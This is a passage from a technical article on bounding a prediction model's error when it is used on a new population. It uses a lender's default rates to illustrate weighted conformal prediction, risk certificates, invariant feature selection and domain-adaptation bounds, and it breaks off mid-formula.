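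The researchers prove that their estimate of the relative ratio converges at the best possible rate if the ratio is smooth enough. They also assume that the weights have a finite moment of some order above two, which is stricter than the finite second moment that Cortes and colleagues needed for known weights. A regression model trained with the estimated weights then learns at a near-optimal rate over a range of smoothness levels. This range widens if the amount of unlabelled data grows as a higher power of the amount of labelled data. That is encouraging for a lender, because applications are cheaper than repayment records. But a convergence rate only describes how fast errors shrink as data accumulate, so it doesn't give a lender with 2,000 loans a bound on its own error.

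### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single guesses into prediction sets that contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, without assuming that the model is any good. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues extended it to covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Suppose that the lender also predicts how many dollars it will lose on each loan and wants ranges that contain the true loss 90% of the time in Region C. It proceeds as follows:

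1. It fits the model on separate data and records a score s_i for each labelled loan, here the absolute difference between predicted and actual loss.
2. For a new applicant with inputs x, it gives each labelled loan the share w(X_i) / (Σ_j w(X_j) + w(x)), and gives the remaining share, w(x) / (Σ_j w(X_j) + w(x)), to an imaginary score of infinity that stands for the new applicant.
3. It finds the smallest threshold λ such that the loans with scores up to λ hold at least 90% of the total.
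4. It reports every loss within λ dollars of the prediction.

If the predictions are within $1,000 for 82% of low-income loans and 98% of high-income loans, a threshold of $1,000 covers 90% of loans at home but only 83.6% in Region C. If they are within $1,500 for 89% and 99%, the weighted method chooses a threshold of about $1,500, which covers 90% in Region C. The imaginary score hardly matters for an applicant with a weight of 1.8. But with 2,000 loans, a weight above about 222 would be more than a tenth of the total, so the threshold would be infinite and the range would include every possible value.

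With known weights, the 90% guarantee holds, but only on average over the labelled samples the lender might have drawn. One unlucky sample can produce a threshold that misses too often for as long as the lender uses it. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds Under Covariate Shift* bounds how often such samples occur. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the weighted method from misses to any bounded loss that does not increase as the threshold rises. It notes that any probabilistic classifier can supply the weights, but leaves the effect of estimating them to future research.

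### Limits that hold for the sample in hand

A certificate, unlike an average guarantee, must hold with high probability for the sample the lender drew. The Learn then Test framework provides this when the source and target populations are the same. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds the permitted level. It keeps the thresholds for which the data reject that hypothesis after a correction for the number of tests, and the user can then pick the best of these by some other measure. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) extends the tests to a new population by multiplying each labelled loss by its importance weight.

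The main experiment used synthetic fraud data. It compared weighting with rejection sampling, which keeps each source case with a probability proportional to its weight so that the remaining cases resemble the target. The detector had to keep its false positive rate, the share of legitimate transactions it flags, below a limit while missing as little fraud as possible. Weighting was consistently less conservative, and the resulting detectors missed less fraud. In a second experiment, on image classification, weighting gave smaller prediction sets.

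Rejection sampling can give a tighter limit than weighting. For Region C, it would keep all 1,000 low-income loans and about 111 of the high-income ones. If 28% of these defaulted, Hoeffding's inequality would give a limit of 31.7%, compared with 32.9% from weighting all 2,000. Both methods need the weights. According to a later comparison by Liu, Qiao and colleagues, Almeida and colleagues assume that the estimated weights reach a certain accuracy, but do not prove that a finite sample achieves it.

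### A certificate with two unknown terms

Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, quantify the effect of that missing accuracy. Their method chooses a threshold by simulation. It multiplies each labelled case's weight by a random number from an exponential distribution and rescales the products to sum to one, which gives one plausible version of the target population. An additional case with the worst possible loss represents the unseen target case. After many repetitions, the method picks the smallest threshold that keeps the risk below the permitted level r in, say, 95% of the versions, and raises it if the ordinary weighted estimate requires a higher one.

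The simulation treats the estimated weights as correct, so Lou and Luo prove a separate limit that does not. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled data,

R_T ≤ r + Δ_w Δ_s + Δ_shift + η.

| Term | Meaning | Can the lender measure it before outcomes arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| Δ_w | Average absolute error of the weights | No, though a collapse in effective sample size reveals some errors |
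| Δ_s | Half the range over which risk varies between inputs | Roughly, from source outcomes |
| Δ_shift | Change in risk among cases with the same inputs | No |
| η | Sampling error | Yes, and effective sample size largely determines it |

Because the error bound is the product Δ_w Δ_s, errors in the weights have little effect if every kind of case is about equally risky. Suppose the lender measures Region C's low-income share as 88% instead of 90%. Its weights become 1.76 and 0.24, each wrong by 0.04. Default rates range from 10% to 30%, so Δ_s is 0.1 and the product is 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. The estimate falls from 28% to 27.6%, so the error exactly equals the bound. The cruder inequality from Enabe and Provasi would have allowed an error of 4 points. Lou and Luo use a similar two-case example to show that the product bound cannot be improved in general.

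The formula gives a certificate only if one can bound Δ_w and Δ_shift from outside knowledge. Lou and Luo conclude that only labelled audits can settle the unmeasurable part. The proof also requires estimating the weights from data not used to choose the threshold.

An experiment on small images of clothing shows how a weight error can stay hidden. Lou and Luo shifted the target population towards images that were hard for the classifier and aimed for a miss rate of at most 10%, allowing failure in 5% of trials. The method failed in 6.5% of trials when the model that estimated the weights was given the classifier's probabilities and summaries of its uncertainty, about the same as the 7.0% with known weights. With only the probabilities, it failed in 28.0%. The estimated weights had become more equal, so the effective sample size stayed near 80% of the actual size and did not reveal the error.

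The method did better on a natural shift, predicting wealth from satellite images in countries absent from the training data. It failed in 1.6% of trials, while a weighted rule with only an average guarantee failed in 18.7%, and two rules that ignored the shift failed in more than a quarter. All these trials had passed a check for overlap. On a simulated problem with 250 labelled cases, the failure rate was 7.9%, clearly above the permitted 5%, so the simulated 95% is not a guarantee. With 10 labelled cases, the method found no acceptable threshold in 93% of trials.

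### Certifying an error rate and an answer rate together

Refusing to certify a model is safe, and so is using one that refers nearly every case to a human. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore set two conditions. At most a share α of the model's own decisions may be wrong, and its answer rate, the share of target cases it decides itself, must be at least β. Their procedure either returns a threshold that meets both conditions with a stated confidence or refuses to certify.

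For example, the lender might want to automate some approvals in Region C with at most 25% of them defaulting. It can approve all high-income applicants, who are 10% of the total, and a random third of the low-income applicants, which adds another 30%. Out of every 100 applicants it approves 40, of whom 10 default. This reaches the 25% limit, so the highest possible answer rate is 40%. If the lender needs an answer rate of only 30%, it has a *slack* of s = 10 percentage points.

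The data needed grow as the slack shrinks. Liu, Qiao and colleagues show that, leaving aside constants and logarithms, certification takes about β/(κs)² labelled source cases and β/s² unlabelled target cases. Here κ is how far the error rate of the last cases accepted exceeds α. For the lender κ is 30% − 25% = 5 points, which gives about 12,000 labelled loans but only 30 unlabelled applications. Halving the slack quadruples both numbers. How close a procedure can come to these rates depends on what it knows about the weights, and the paper distinguishes three cases:

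- *Known weights.* The procedure receives the exact weight of every input and achieves these rates.
- *A cap only.* The procedure knows that no weight exceeds some maximum and nothing else.
- *Constant weights within groups.* Before seeing the data, the user divides the inputs into K groups and assumes that all cases in a group have the same weight, which the procedure then estimates.

### Why a cap on the weights is not enough

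If all that is known about the weights is a cap on their size, no valid procedure can match the known-weight rates, however much data it has. Liu, Qiao and colleagues prove this for α and β both equal to 50% and any cap of at least 2. Even with a slack of 25 points, for every sample size there is some population on which a valid procedure has at least a 50% chance of failing to certify the model.

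A simplified lending case shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose every possible application form is different, the form determines whether the applicant defaults, and a random half of the forms at home belong to defaulters. With weights capped at 2, a new region could contain only the defaulters' forms, each twice as common as at home, or only the repayers' forms. Covariate shift holds in both cases. If there are enough possible forms, none in the new region's sample will match one on record, and the lender cannot tell the two regions apart. A valid procedure must refuse to certify the model in the first region, so it must also refuse in the second, where everyone repays. Lou and Luo cite a related proof by Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen that prediction sets with a finite-sample guarantee under unknown covariate shift are necessarily uninformative.

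A cap on the weights still limits the target risk, but less tightly than known weights do. If no weight exceeds 1.8, the target risk is at most 1.8 times the source risk, or 36% for the lender. More data would reduce the sampling error in this bound but would not lower it to the 28% that known weights give.

Assuming constant weights within groups makes certification possible again. The procedure uses one part of the data to estimate each group's weight as its share of target cases divided by its share of source cases, clipped at the cap. On another part it computes, for each threshold, the average of

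ŵ(X) · S · (L − α),

where S is 1 if the model decides the case and 0 if it refers it, and L is 1 for a wrong decision. With correct weights, the true average is zero or less exactly when at most a share α of the model's decisions are wrong. The procedure requires an upper confidence limit on this average to lie below zero by a margin that covers errors in the weights. Checking the answer rate needs no weights, only a lower confidence limit computed from unlabelled target cases.

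### The audit of 1,024 settings

Liu, Qiao and colleagues tested the procedures and several alternatives on a grid of 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 repetitions of each. They counted a violation when a certified threshold actually broke at least one of the two promises.

| Method | Settings certified | Settings with a statistically clear excess of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Known weights | 583 | 0 |
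| Estimated group weights, with a margin for their error | 8 | 0 |
| Plug-in estimates, with no joint guarantee | 1,024 | 662 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Certificate without a required answer rate | 112 | 108 |

The two guaranteed methods had no violations in the settings they certified. Plug-in estimates certified every setting but were unreliable in almost two thirds of them. Weighted conformal prediction performed poorly, partly because its guarantee applies to the average miss rate over all target cases, not to errors within the subset of cases where the model issues a decision.

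The drop from 583 settings to 8 occurs because the estimated-weight method needs far more data. In one setting, the known-weight method began to certify at 4,096 cases and always certified at 16,384. The estimated-weight method needed 524,288 and 1,048,576, which is 128 and 64 times as many. These ratios overstate the effect of estimating the weights alone, because the two methods also differ in how they divide the permitted failure probability and how they check the answer rate. Replacing the risk test with one based on betting left the method about as conservative. The researchers have not proved that all the extra data is necessary, and a better estimator of the weights might need fewer cases.

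The number of groups matters as much as the number of cases. With about a million cases, the method certified every time with 4 groups, 72% of the time with 8, and never with 16 or more. But coarser groups make it harder to believe the assumption that everyone in a group has the same weight. If the lender's only groups were the two income bands, applicants with unstable jobs might be more common in Region C within each band, and their weights would differ from those of other applicants in the same band. When Liu, Qiao and colleagues simulated weights that varied with the error rate inside groups, the method issued false certificates that could not be detected from its output.

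They also ran the method on real language data. Two language models answered questions about passages, with labelled cases from SQuAD, which is based on Wikipedia, and target cases from NewsQA, which is based on news articles. The researchers required at most 10% wrong answers and an answer rate of at least 60%. Without using any target labels, the method gave no guarantee in any of the 1,000 trials for each model. The researchers afterwards examined the labels of 4,212 target questions and estimated that, within the error limit, the weaker model, Llama-3-8B, could have answered only 5.0% of questions and the stronger one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 20.9%. Even with 20% wrong answers allowed, the stronger model would have reached only 52.5%.

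Plug-in estimates indicated success for Llama-3-8B in 99.9% of trials, although 27.8% of its answers were wrong. The method therefore correctly withheld a certificate. But this is weak evidence that it can distinguish feasible demands from infeasible ones, because it also withheld certificates in hundreds of simulated settings where certification was possible with known weights.

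## Second view: keep only features whose link to the outcome is stable

Covariate shift requires the chance of default to stay the same given everything on the application form. If the form has forty fields, one field with an unstable link to default is enough to break this assumption. On the second view, the lender should make the assumption for only a few well-chosen fields and use a model that ignores the rest. Such a model may be less accurate on the original population, but its error on a new one is easier to bound.

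Suppose half of the lender's 2,000 loans came from a city branch and half from a rural branch, and the form also records whether the applicant owns a home. At both branches, half of the applicants in each income band own one. City owners default less often than renters with similar incomes because they can borrow against their homes. Rural owners default more often than renters with similar incomes because a large employer nearby has closed and they cannot sell their houses.

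| | City branch | Rural branch |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income loans | 700 | 300 |
| High-income loans | 300 | 700 |
| Default rate, low-income owners | 20% | 40% |
| Default rate, low-income renters | 40% | 20% |
| Default rate, all low-income | 30% | 30% |
| Default rate, high-income owners | 6% | 14% |
| Default rate, high-income renters | 14% | 6% |
| Default rate, all high-income | 10% | 10% |
| Default rate overall | 24% | 16% |

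An *invariant feature set* is a set of inputs given which the outcome has the same distribution in every population considered. If X_A stands for the inputs in a set A, then A is invariant when

P_e(Y | X_A) = P_e′(Y | X_A) for all populations e and e′.

Income alone is invariant across the two branches, but income and ownership together are not. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, point out that ordinary covariate shift is the special case in which the full set of inputs is invariant. Assuming that some subset of the inputs is invariant is therefore weaker than assuming covariate shift.

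### Why the causes of an outcome qualify

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, explain why causes make good candidates. Suppose that the outcome arises as

Y = g(X_A, ε),

where A contains all the direct causes of Y, and ε is random noise that is independent of them and has the same distribution everywhere. A new region may have a different mix of incomes, and home ownership may mean something different there. As long as the function g and the noise stay the same, the distribution of Y given X_A stays the same too.

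This reasoning fails if g itself changes, for example because Region C has a different bankruptcy law or the lender charges more interest there.

The set must also contain all the direct causes. Suppose losing a job leads to default only by reducing income. Job loss would then predict default less strongly in a region with generous unemployment benefits, even if income predicted it as well as ever. Omitting a direct cause is a problem when that cause becomes more or less common. For example, the hidden financial trouble may cause both a low stated income and a later default. If such trouble is more common in Region C at every income level, the link between income and default is not invariant there. Peters and colleagues mainly treat the case in which no hidden variable influences the outcome, and extend their results to some cases with hidden variables.

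An invariant set can include effects of the outcome as well as its causes. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in patient populations with different skin tones. Some symptoms look different on different skin, while others may not. A symptom that appears the same way in both populations can be added to the causes, and the larger set predicts better.

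### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues developed a procedure, invariant causal prediction, for finding causes by searching for invariance:

1. Divide the labelled data into environments, such as branches, that may differ in any way except in the outcome's own mechanism.
2. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that the outcome has the same distribution given those inputs in all environments.
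3. Keep every subset for which the test does not reject the hypothesis.
4. Return the inputs that appear in all of the subsets kept.

The lender's two inputs, income and ownership, have four subsets. The empty set fails because the overall default rates differ, at 24% and 16%. Ownership alone fails because 32.2% of city renters default, compared with 10.2% of rural renters. Income and ownership together fail, as the table shows. Only income passes, so the procedure returns it.

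Each test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a true hypothesis, so the set of direct causes, A*, is among the subsets kept with probability at least 95%. If A* is kept, the intersection of the kept subsets cannot contain anything outside it. Every input returned is therefore a direct cause, with 95% confidence. The procedure needs no correction for the number of subsets it tests, because this guarantee depends only on the test of A*.

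This controls only false discoveries, so the procedure may miss causes or return no features. If the two branches were identical, every subset would pass, including the empty one, so the intersection would be empty. Kostin and colleagues note that in practice the result is often empty or contains only a few of the causes. When they applied the procedure to gene-expression data with many unobserved influences, no subset passed.

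Passing the test does not prove that a set is invariant, which is a further problem for a lender that wants a certificate. With 50 loans from each branch instead of 1,000, the test would often fail to detect that the effect of ownership reverses. The set of income and ownership would then pass, and a lender that used the largest set that passed would rely on ownership. The guarantee also does not imply that the returned inputs form an invariant set, because a subset of the causes may not be invariant.

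Even perfect knowledge of the source environments cannot show that a feature's link to the outcome holds in the target. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that we can use labelled source data to test whether the link is invariant across the sources, but not whether it stays the same in the target.

### Why ignoring the other inputs is the safest choice

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that, if a set of features is invariant, predicting the average outcome given those features minimises the worst-case squared error. The worst case is over all populations in which the set remains invariant, subject to a technical condition on which inputs can occur. They prove linear and nonlinear versions of the theorem.

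In the lender's example, no model that uses income, home ownership or both can have a lower worst-case error than the best model that uses income alone. To prove this, take any population in which income is invariant, and imagine a twin population with the same incomes and defaults, but where a coin toss decides who owns a home. Ownership carries no information in the twin, so no model can beat the income-only model there. The income-only model ignores ownership, so it has the same error in both populations. Any rival's worst-case error is therefore at least as high as the income-only model's error in the original population. This holds whichever population we start from, so the rival's worst-case error is also at least as high as the income-only model's worst-case error.

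Suppose the lender predicts each applicant's default probability and scores the predictions by squared error. For low-income applicants, predicting 30% for everyone gives an error of 0.21 in both branches. A model fitted to the city branch predicts 20% for owners and 40% for renters, which lowers the error there by 0.01, to 0.20. In the rural branch, where the link between ownership and default reverses, the same predictions raise the error by 0.03, to 0.24.

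The theorem compares models given a particular invariant set, but it does not indicate which set to use when there are several, as *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) notes. In one of that paper's examples, choosing the invariant set with the lowest error on the source data gives a worst-case error of 3/4, when another invariant set would give 2/3. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that a subset of the stable inputs can have a lower worst-case error than the full set, and proposes estimating the worst-case error for each subset and choosing the subset with the lowest.

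### Weighting only the invariant inputs

If income is invariant in every region, a lender that approves everyone can have a default rate of at most 30%, apart from sampling error, because 30% is the rate in the riskier band. Applications from Region C allow a lower limit. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues observe that any method for covariate shift can be applied to the invariant set alone. For a model that uses only the inputs in A, the weighting identity becomes

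R_T(f) = E_S[ w_A(X_A) ℓ(f(X_A), Y) ], where w_A(x_A) = P_T(x_A) / P_S(x_A).

The restriction on the model matters because, if the model also used ownership, its average error among people with the same income could change with the number of owners or with the link between ownership and default. The lender's current model satisfies the restriction because it approves everyone and uses no inputs.

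Weights on fewer inputs are also less variable. The weight w_A(x_A) is the average of the full weights w(X) over source cases that share the value x_A:

E_S[ w(X) | X_A = x_A ] = Σ P_S(x | x_A) · P_T(x) / P_S(x) = Σ P_T(x) / P_S(x_A) = w_A(x_A),

where the sums run over all inputs x that agree with x_A. By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

w_A(x_A)² ≤ E_S[ w(X)² | X_A = x_A ].

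Averaging both sides over the source population gives E_S[w_A²] ≤ E_S[w²], so the effective sample size with weights on the invariant set is at least as large as with full weights. The largest weight also cannot increase, because an average never exceeds the largest of its terms.

Suppose that 90% of applicants in each income band in Region C own homes, compared with half of the applicants in the lender's records. The table compares the expected values of the weighted averages when weighting by income alone and when weighting by income and ownership.

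| | Income only | Income and ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 1.8 | 3.24 |
| Second moment of the weights | 1.64 | 2.69 |
| Effective sample size | 1,220 | 744 |
| Weighted default rate | 28.0% | 25.2% |
| 95% margin, Hoeffding | 4.9 points | 8.9 points |
| 95% limit | 32.9% | 34.1% |

If income is invariant, the true rate in Region C is 28%. Weighting by both inputs gives 25.2% because it assumes owners there default at the same rate as owners in the pooled records, which mix two opposite patterns. More data would only make this wrong answer look more certain, and with about 21,000 loans, the limit based on both inputs would fall below the true rate.

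A small invariant set also makes the weights easier to estimate and the overlap condition easier to satisfy. The certificate that Liu, Qiao and colleagues built from estimated weights worked only with a handful of groups, and forty yes-or-no fields would create about a trillion groups. But if the lender uses its own loans to choose the set, it needs separate loans for the certificate. Splitting the 2,000 loans evenly between the two tasks would widen the income-only margin from 4.9 to 7.0 points.

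Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, use the same weights to check a model on the source data. A model that ignores unstable inputs should have the same risk in every environment once the weights equalise the mix of invariant inputs. For the lender, reweighting the city loans to the rural income mix gives 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%, exactly the rural default rate. Without weights, the city rate would be 24%, and a rule that demanded equal risks would wrongly reject the model. Wong and colleagues show that training methods based on equal risks can fail for this reason when the share of harder-to-predict cases changes.

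### When a model with unstable inputs is more accurate

The lender's current model has no accuracy to lose by ignoring ownership, but most models do. Kostin and colleagues work through an example with four inputs and a numerical outcome:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + U_Y, X₃ = Y + U₃ + μ₃, X₄ = Y + U₄ + μ₄.

X₁ and X₂ cause the outcome, which in turn causes X₃ and X₄. Each U is independent noise with variance 1, and μ₃ and μ₄ are constants that can differ between populations. From source to target, the averages of X₁ and X₂ and the constant μ₃ each rise by t, while μ₄ stays the same. The risk is the average squared error of the best linear model fitted to the source.

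The causes predict Y up to the noise U_Y, so a model that uses only X₁ and X₂ has a risk of 1 in both populations. X₄ is another measurement of Y, with independent noise of the same size. Averaging the two measurements halves the variance, so the set {X₁, X₂, X₄} has a risk of 1/2, also in both populations. Adding X₃ as a third measurement lowers the source risk to 1/3. But in the target, X₃ is too high by t. The model gives it a weight of one third, so every prediction is too high by t/3, which adds t²/9 to the risk.

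| Shift t | Causes only | Causes and stable effect | All four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 1.22 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.45 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

The full model is the most accurate until t reaches √(3/2), about 1.22 times the standard deviation of the noise, and it beats the causes-only model up to twice that shift. But someone who knows nothing about t cannot bound the full model's target risk, while the invariant sets' bounds of 1 and 1/2 hold for every t. Someone who knew that t was at most 1 could certify the full model's risk at 0.44, lower than for either invariant set. Restricting a model to invariant inputs is therefore most useful when shifts may be large and their size cannot be bounded.

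This example concerns a single target population. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average performance over many target populations, in a model where the link between the outcome and one of its effects varies at random. If the link varies around zero, the invariant model has a lower average error than a model fitted to all inputs. If it varies around another value, the invariant model has a lower average error only when the variation is large enough. Kostin and colleagues note that ordinary models trained on all inputs often outperform invariant ones on realistic benchmarks.

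Labelled target cases could be used to choose between two candidate models. Kostin and colleagues show that the number needed depends on Δ, the difference between the candidates' target risks. If source data are plentiful and the better candidate is close to the best linear model for the target, about 1/Δ labelled target cases are enough to do as well as the better candidate, provided this number also meets a minimum that depends on the number of inputs. Choosing the candidate with the lower average error on the labelled cases can require about 1/Δ². The researchers also prove that with fewer than a constant times 1/Δ labelled cases, any algorithm can end up at least Δ/8 worse than the better candidate, with some fixed probability.

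In the example, the margin between the full model and the set {X₁, X₂, X₄} is 0.83 at t = 3 but only 0.02 at t = 1.3, so distinguishing them takes about 40 times as many labels at t = 1.3. A wrong choice there would also do far less harm. Medium shifts caused the most trouble in the researchers' simulations. With four labelled target cases, their procedure could not reliably reject models that were already doing worse than the invariant ones. Using eight cases removed much of the excess error.

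### Invariant risk minimization

Testing subsets of inputs makes little sense for images, where no single pixel causes the outcome. Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed invariant risk minimization in 2019 to learn stable features from such data. The method looks for a model f for which the average outcome given the model's output, E_e[Y | f(X)], is the same in every environment. In practice, it adds a penalty to the training loss based on how quickly the error in each environment changes when one scales the model's output slightly up or down. If the output equals the average outcome in every environment, no rescaling reduces the error and the penalty is zero.

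An unstable combination of inputs can pass this check when there are too few environments. Suppose the lender buys two scores for each applicant. Both scores average 0 among people who repay, in every region. Among people who default, the first score averages 1 and the second 3 in the city branch, while the first averages 3 and the second 1 in the rural branch. Neither score has a stable link to default, but their sum averages 4 among defaulters in both branches. If the noise in the scores is the same in both branches and unrelated to income, a model that uses income and the sum predicts default equally well in each. This model is invariant across the branches and more accurate than one that uses income alone, so invariant risk minimization selects it. In Region C, both scores might average −1 among defaulters, and the model would rate the applicants most likely to default as the safest.

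In general, suppose there are d unstable inputs, and let the vector μ_e list their average values among defaulters in environment e. A combination with weights v looks stable if v · μ_e equals the same number, say 1, in every environment. With E environments, this gives E equations in d unknowns, which normally have a solution if E is at most d and none if E is larger. Wong and colleagues prove that a linear model that passes their weighted check ignores all the unstable inputs. Their theorem therefore requires more environments than unstable inputs. A lender with 30 unstable fields would need at least 31 branches, and the branches would have to differ from one another in enough ways.

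The result depends on how the labelled populations differ as well as on how many there are. In the four-input example from Kostin and colleagues, suppose that the labelled data come from two populations that differ only in the average of X₁. The outcome then has the same distribution given all four inputs in both populations, so invariant risk minimization keeps X₃ and returns the full model, whose risk is 1/3 + t²/9. In invariant causal prediction, every subset that contains X₁ passes the test, so the procedure returns X₁ alone. X₁ is a cause of the outcome, consistent with the method's guarantee, but a model that uses only X₁ misses the change in X₂, and its target risk is 2 + t².

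The penalty can also fail when environments outnumber the unstable inputs. *From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear model in which the average of an unstable input shifts by β_e in environment e. Its version of the penalty detects such an input through a signal proportional to the variance of β_e² across environments. If the shifts are −1, 1 and 1, their squares are equal, so the signal is zero.

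### How matching the inputs can reverse the labels

A popular alternative learns features whose overall distribution is the same in the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this domain invariant projection in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*. It needs only one source population and uses the target inputs, which the methods above ignore during training. But matching the distributions of inputs gives no information about how those inputs relate to the outcome.

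Suppose the lender has outcomes from the city branch but only applications from the rural branch. The share of low-income applicants falls from 70% in the city to 30% in the rural area, so a method that requires matching distributions discards income, even though income is the reliable input. The method keeps ownership because the share of owners is 50% in both places. In the city, 15.8% of owners and 32.2% of renters default, so the lender learns to prefer owners. In the rural area the relationship reverses, and 21.8% of owners and 10.2% of renters default.

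Wu and colleagues define a *label-flipping feature* as one whose correlation with some class has opposite signs in the source and target. They note that a model built on such features can do worse than random guessing and that there is currently no practical way to check whether input matching has found truly invariant features.

Their remedy starts from *conditionally invariant components*, which are features whose distribution given the outcome is the same in every source population and in the target:

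P_e( φ(X) | Y ) = P_T( φ(X) | Y ).

This is the label shift assumption applied to some features instead of all of them. It differs from requiring a feature set to be invariant, which is a condition on the outcome given the features. Income is an invariant feature set for the two branches but not a conditionally invariant component, because 87.5% of city defaulters have low incomes, compared with 56% of rural defaulters. A symptom that a disease always produces in the same way would be a conditionally invariant component.

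Conditionally invariant components make it possible to correct for a change in the mix of outcomes even when other inputs shift as well. They also help detect label flipping without target labels. Suppose a classifier built on these components is wrong on at most 10% of target cases, and another classifier disagrees with it on 40%. At least one is wrong whenever they disagree, so the other classifier must be wrong on at least 30%. Wu and colleagues prove lower bounds on target risk that can be used to detect label flipping. They also combine the two approaches by matching the learned features jointly with the conditionally invariant components, and prove that this reduces the chance of label flipping for certain causal models.

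This approach needs several labelled source populations to find the components, and the data can show only that a component is stable across those sources. Wu and colleagues argue that a component that is stable across varied sources is likely to be stable in the target too. But in the lender's case, a component that looked the same in both branches could still behave differently in Region C, as the sum of the two scores did.

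### Two selection methods from 2026

Vlontzos and colleagues propose a method for finding unstable inputs in an already trained model. For each input and environment, it replaces the input's values with random draws from a reference environment and records how much the model's output changes on average. The input's score is the variance of these changes across environments divided by the square of their mean. A score of zero indicates a causal input, and a positive score indicates an unstable one.

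In a linear model with at least three environments, the researchers prove that the scores separate the two kinds of input perfectly. The conditions are strict:

- the causal inputs must have the same distribution in every environment;
- the averages of the unstable inputs must move, and by the same amount for each input;
- the environments must not all lie at the same distance from the reference.

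The lender's branches violate the first two. If a third branch also had its own income mix and an even split between owners and renters, income would generally get a positive score and ownership a score of zero, the reverse of the right answer. Vlontzos and colleagues warn about this failure and restrict the method to settings such as faulty equipment or laboratory batches, where the shifts mostly affect unstable inputs. Weak shifts are also a problem, because halving a small shift divides the score by about 16.

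In simulations that met the conditions, the method ranked every unstable input above every causal one, but on real data it did little better than chance. The real data came from two public datasets, on bicycle hire and wine quality, and the researchers used domain knowledge to judge which inputs were causal. Each ranking's score was the probability that it put a randomly chosen causal input and a randomly chosen unstable one in the right order. Random guessing would score 50%. The variants of the method scored between 48% and 69% on bicycle hire and between 44% and 63% on wine. On bicycle hire, 75% of the seven inputs that the best variants ranked as most causal were causal, but eight of the twelve inputs were causal, so a random choice would average 67%.

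Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, give up exact identification and search for subsets with a low value of

average loss + λ · variance of the loss across environments,

where λ sets the importance of stability. A generative model trained on plausible subsets guides the search, and results from invariant causal prediction make some inputs more likely to appear in those subsets. The method had the best average performance on all twelve datasets in the study. Two of them concern credit. On German Credit it scored 0.725 and on UCI Credit Card 0.762, compared with 0.712 and 0.748 for invariant causal prediction. The measure was macro F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases and gives each class equal importance.

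These results provide little evidence about how the method handles a reversal like that of home ownership. Malarkkan and colleagues created the environments by splitting or transforming the data so that the input distributions differed. The search also fits a separate predictor in each environment, so an input can score well even if its effect reverses. For the lender's two branches, adding ownership to income would reduce the average squared error from 0.150 to 0.144 and the gap between the branches from 0.048 to 0.045. The method's criterion would therefore favour including ownership, although a single model that relied on it would fail in one of the branches.

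The search is not guaranteed to find the best subset, and neither method bounds the target risk. A lender could use either to suggest which fields to keep, then certify the resulting model on separate loans with weights on those fields. The certificate would hold only if the chosen fields were invariant in Region C.

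## Third view: bound the risk over every shift of limited size

Reweighting and invariance methods both need some probability to be exactly the same in the source and target populations, but small differences between regions are likely. On the third view, the lender should assume that everything can change, but only by a limited total amount, and calculate the highest risk possible within that limit. The certificate then still holds if the covariate shift assumption is slightly wrong. It is difficult to decide how large a shift to allow.

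### Source error, divergence and the best joint model

The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation took an older bound as their starting point. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give its standard form. For every model h in a chosen class, such as all linear classifiers,

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The lender can measure the source error R_S(h) on its labelled loans.

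The divergence term ½ d(S, T) is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Estimating it requires no outcomes and can use the same kind of source-versus-target classifier that supplies importance weights. If the best such classifier has accuracy a, averaged over the two populations, the term is 2a − 1.

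The last term, λ, is the combined source and target error of h*, the model in the class that minimizes this sum. When h is wrong on a target case, either h* is also wrong or the two models disagree, so R_T(h) is at most R_T(h*) plus their disagreement rate on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½ d(S, T), and the source rate is at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound, with R_S(h*) + R_T(h*) as λ.

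λ includes the target error of h*, so computing λ requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ would not need to adapt a source model. In their experiments on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, they treat λ as negligible because one good classifier probably exists for all products.

In the credit example, λ is large, as is the similar term in the bound from Amoukou and colleagues. Suppose the lender's class contains the four models that decide by income band alone. Region B's low-income share is 60% instead of 50%, so the divergence term is 10 percentage points. The lender's own model, which predicts repayment for everyone, is the best joint model under both covariate shift and label shift, so λ already includes the target risk that the lender wanted to bound. Under covariate shift, λ is 20% + 22% = 42%, and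 the bound is 72%. Under label shift, λ is 20% + 52% = 72%, and the bound is 102%.

Estimating the divergence from m unlabelled cases per population adds a further

4 √( (2D ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ),

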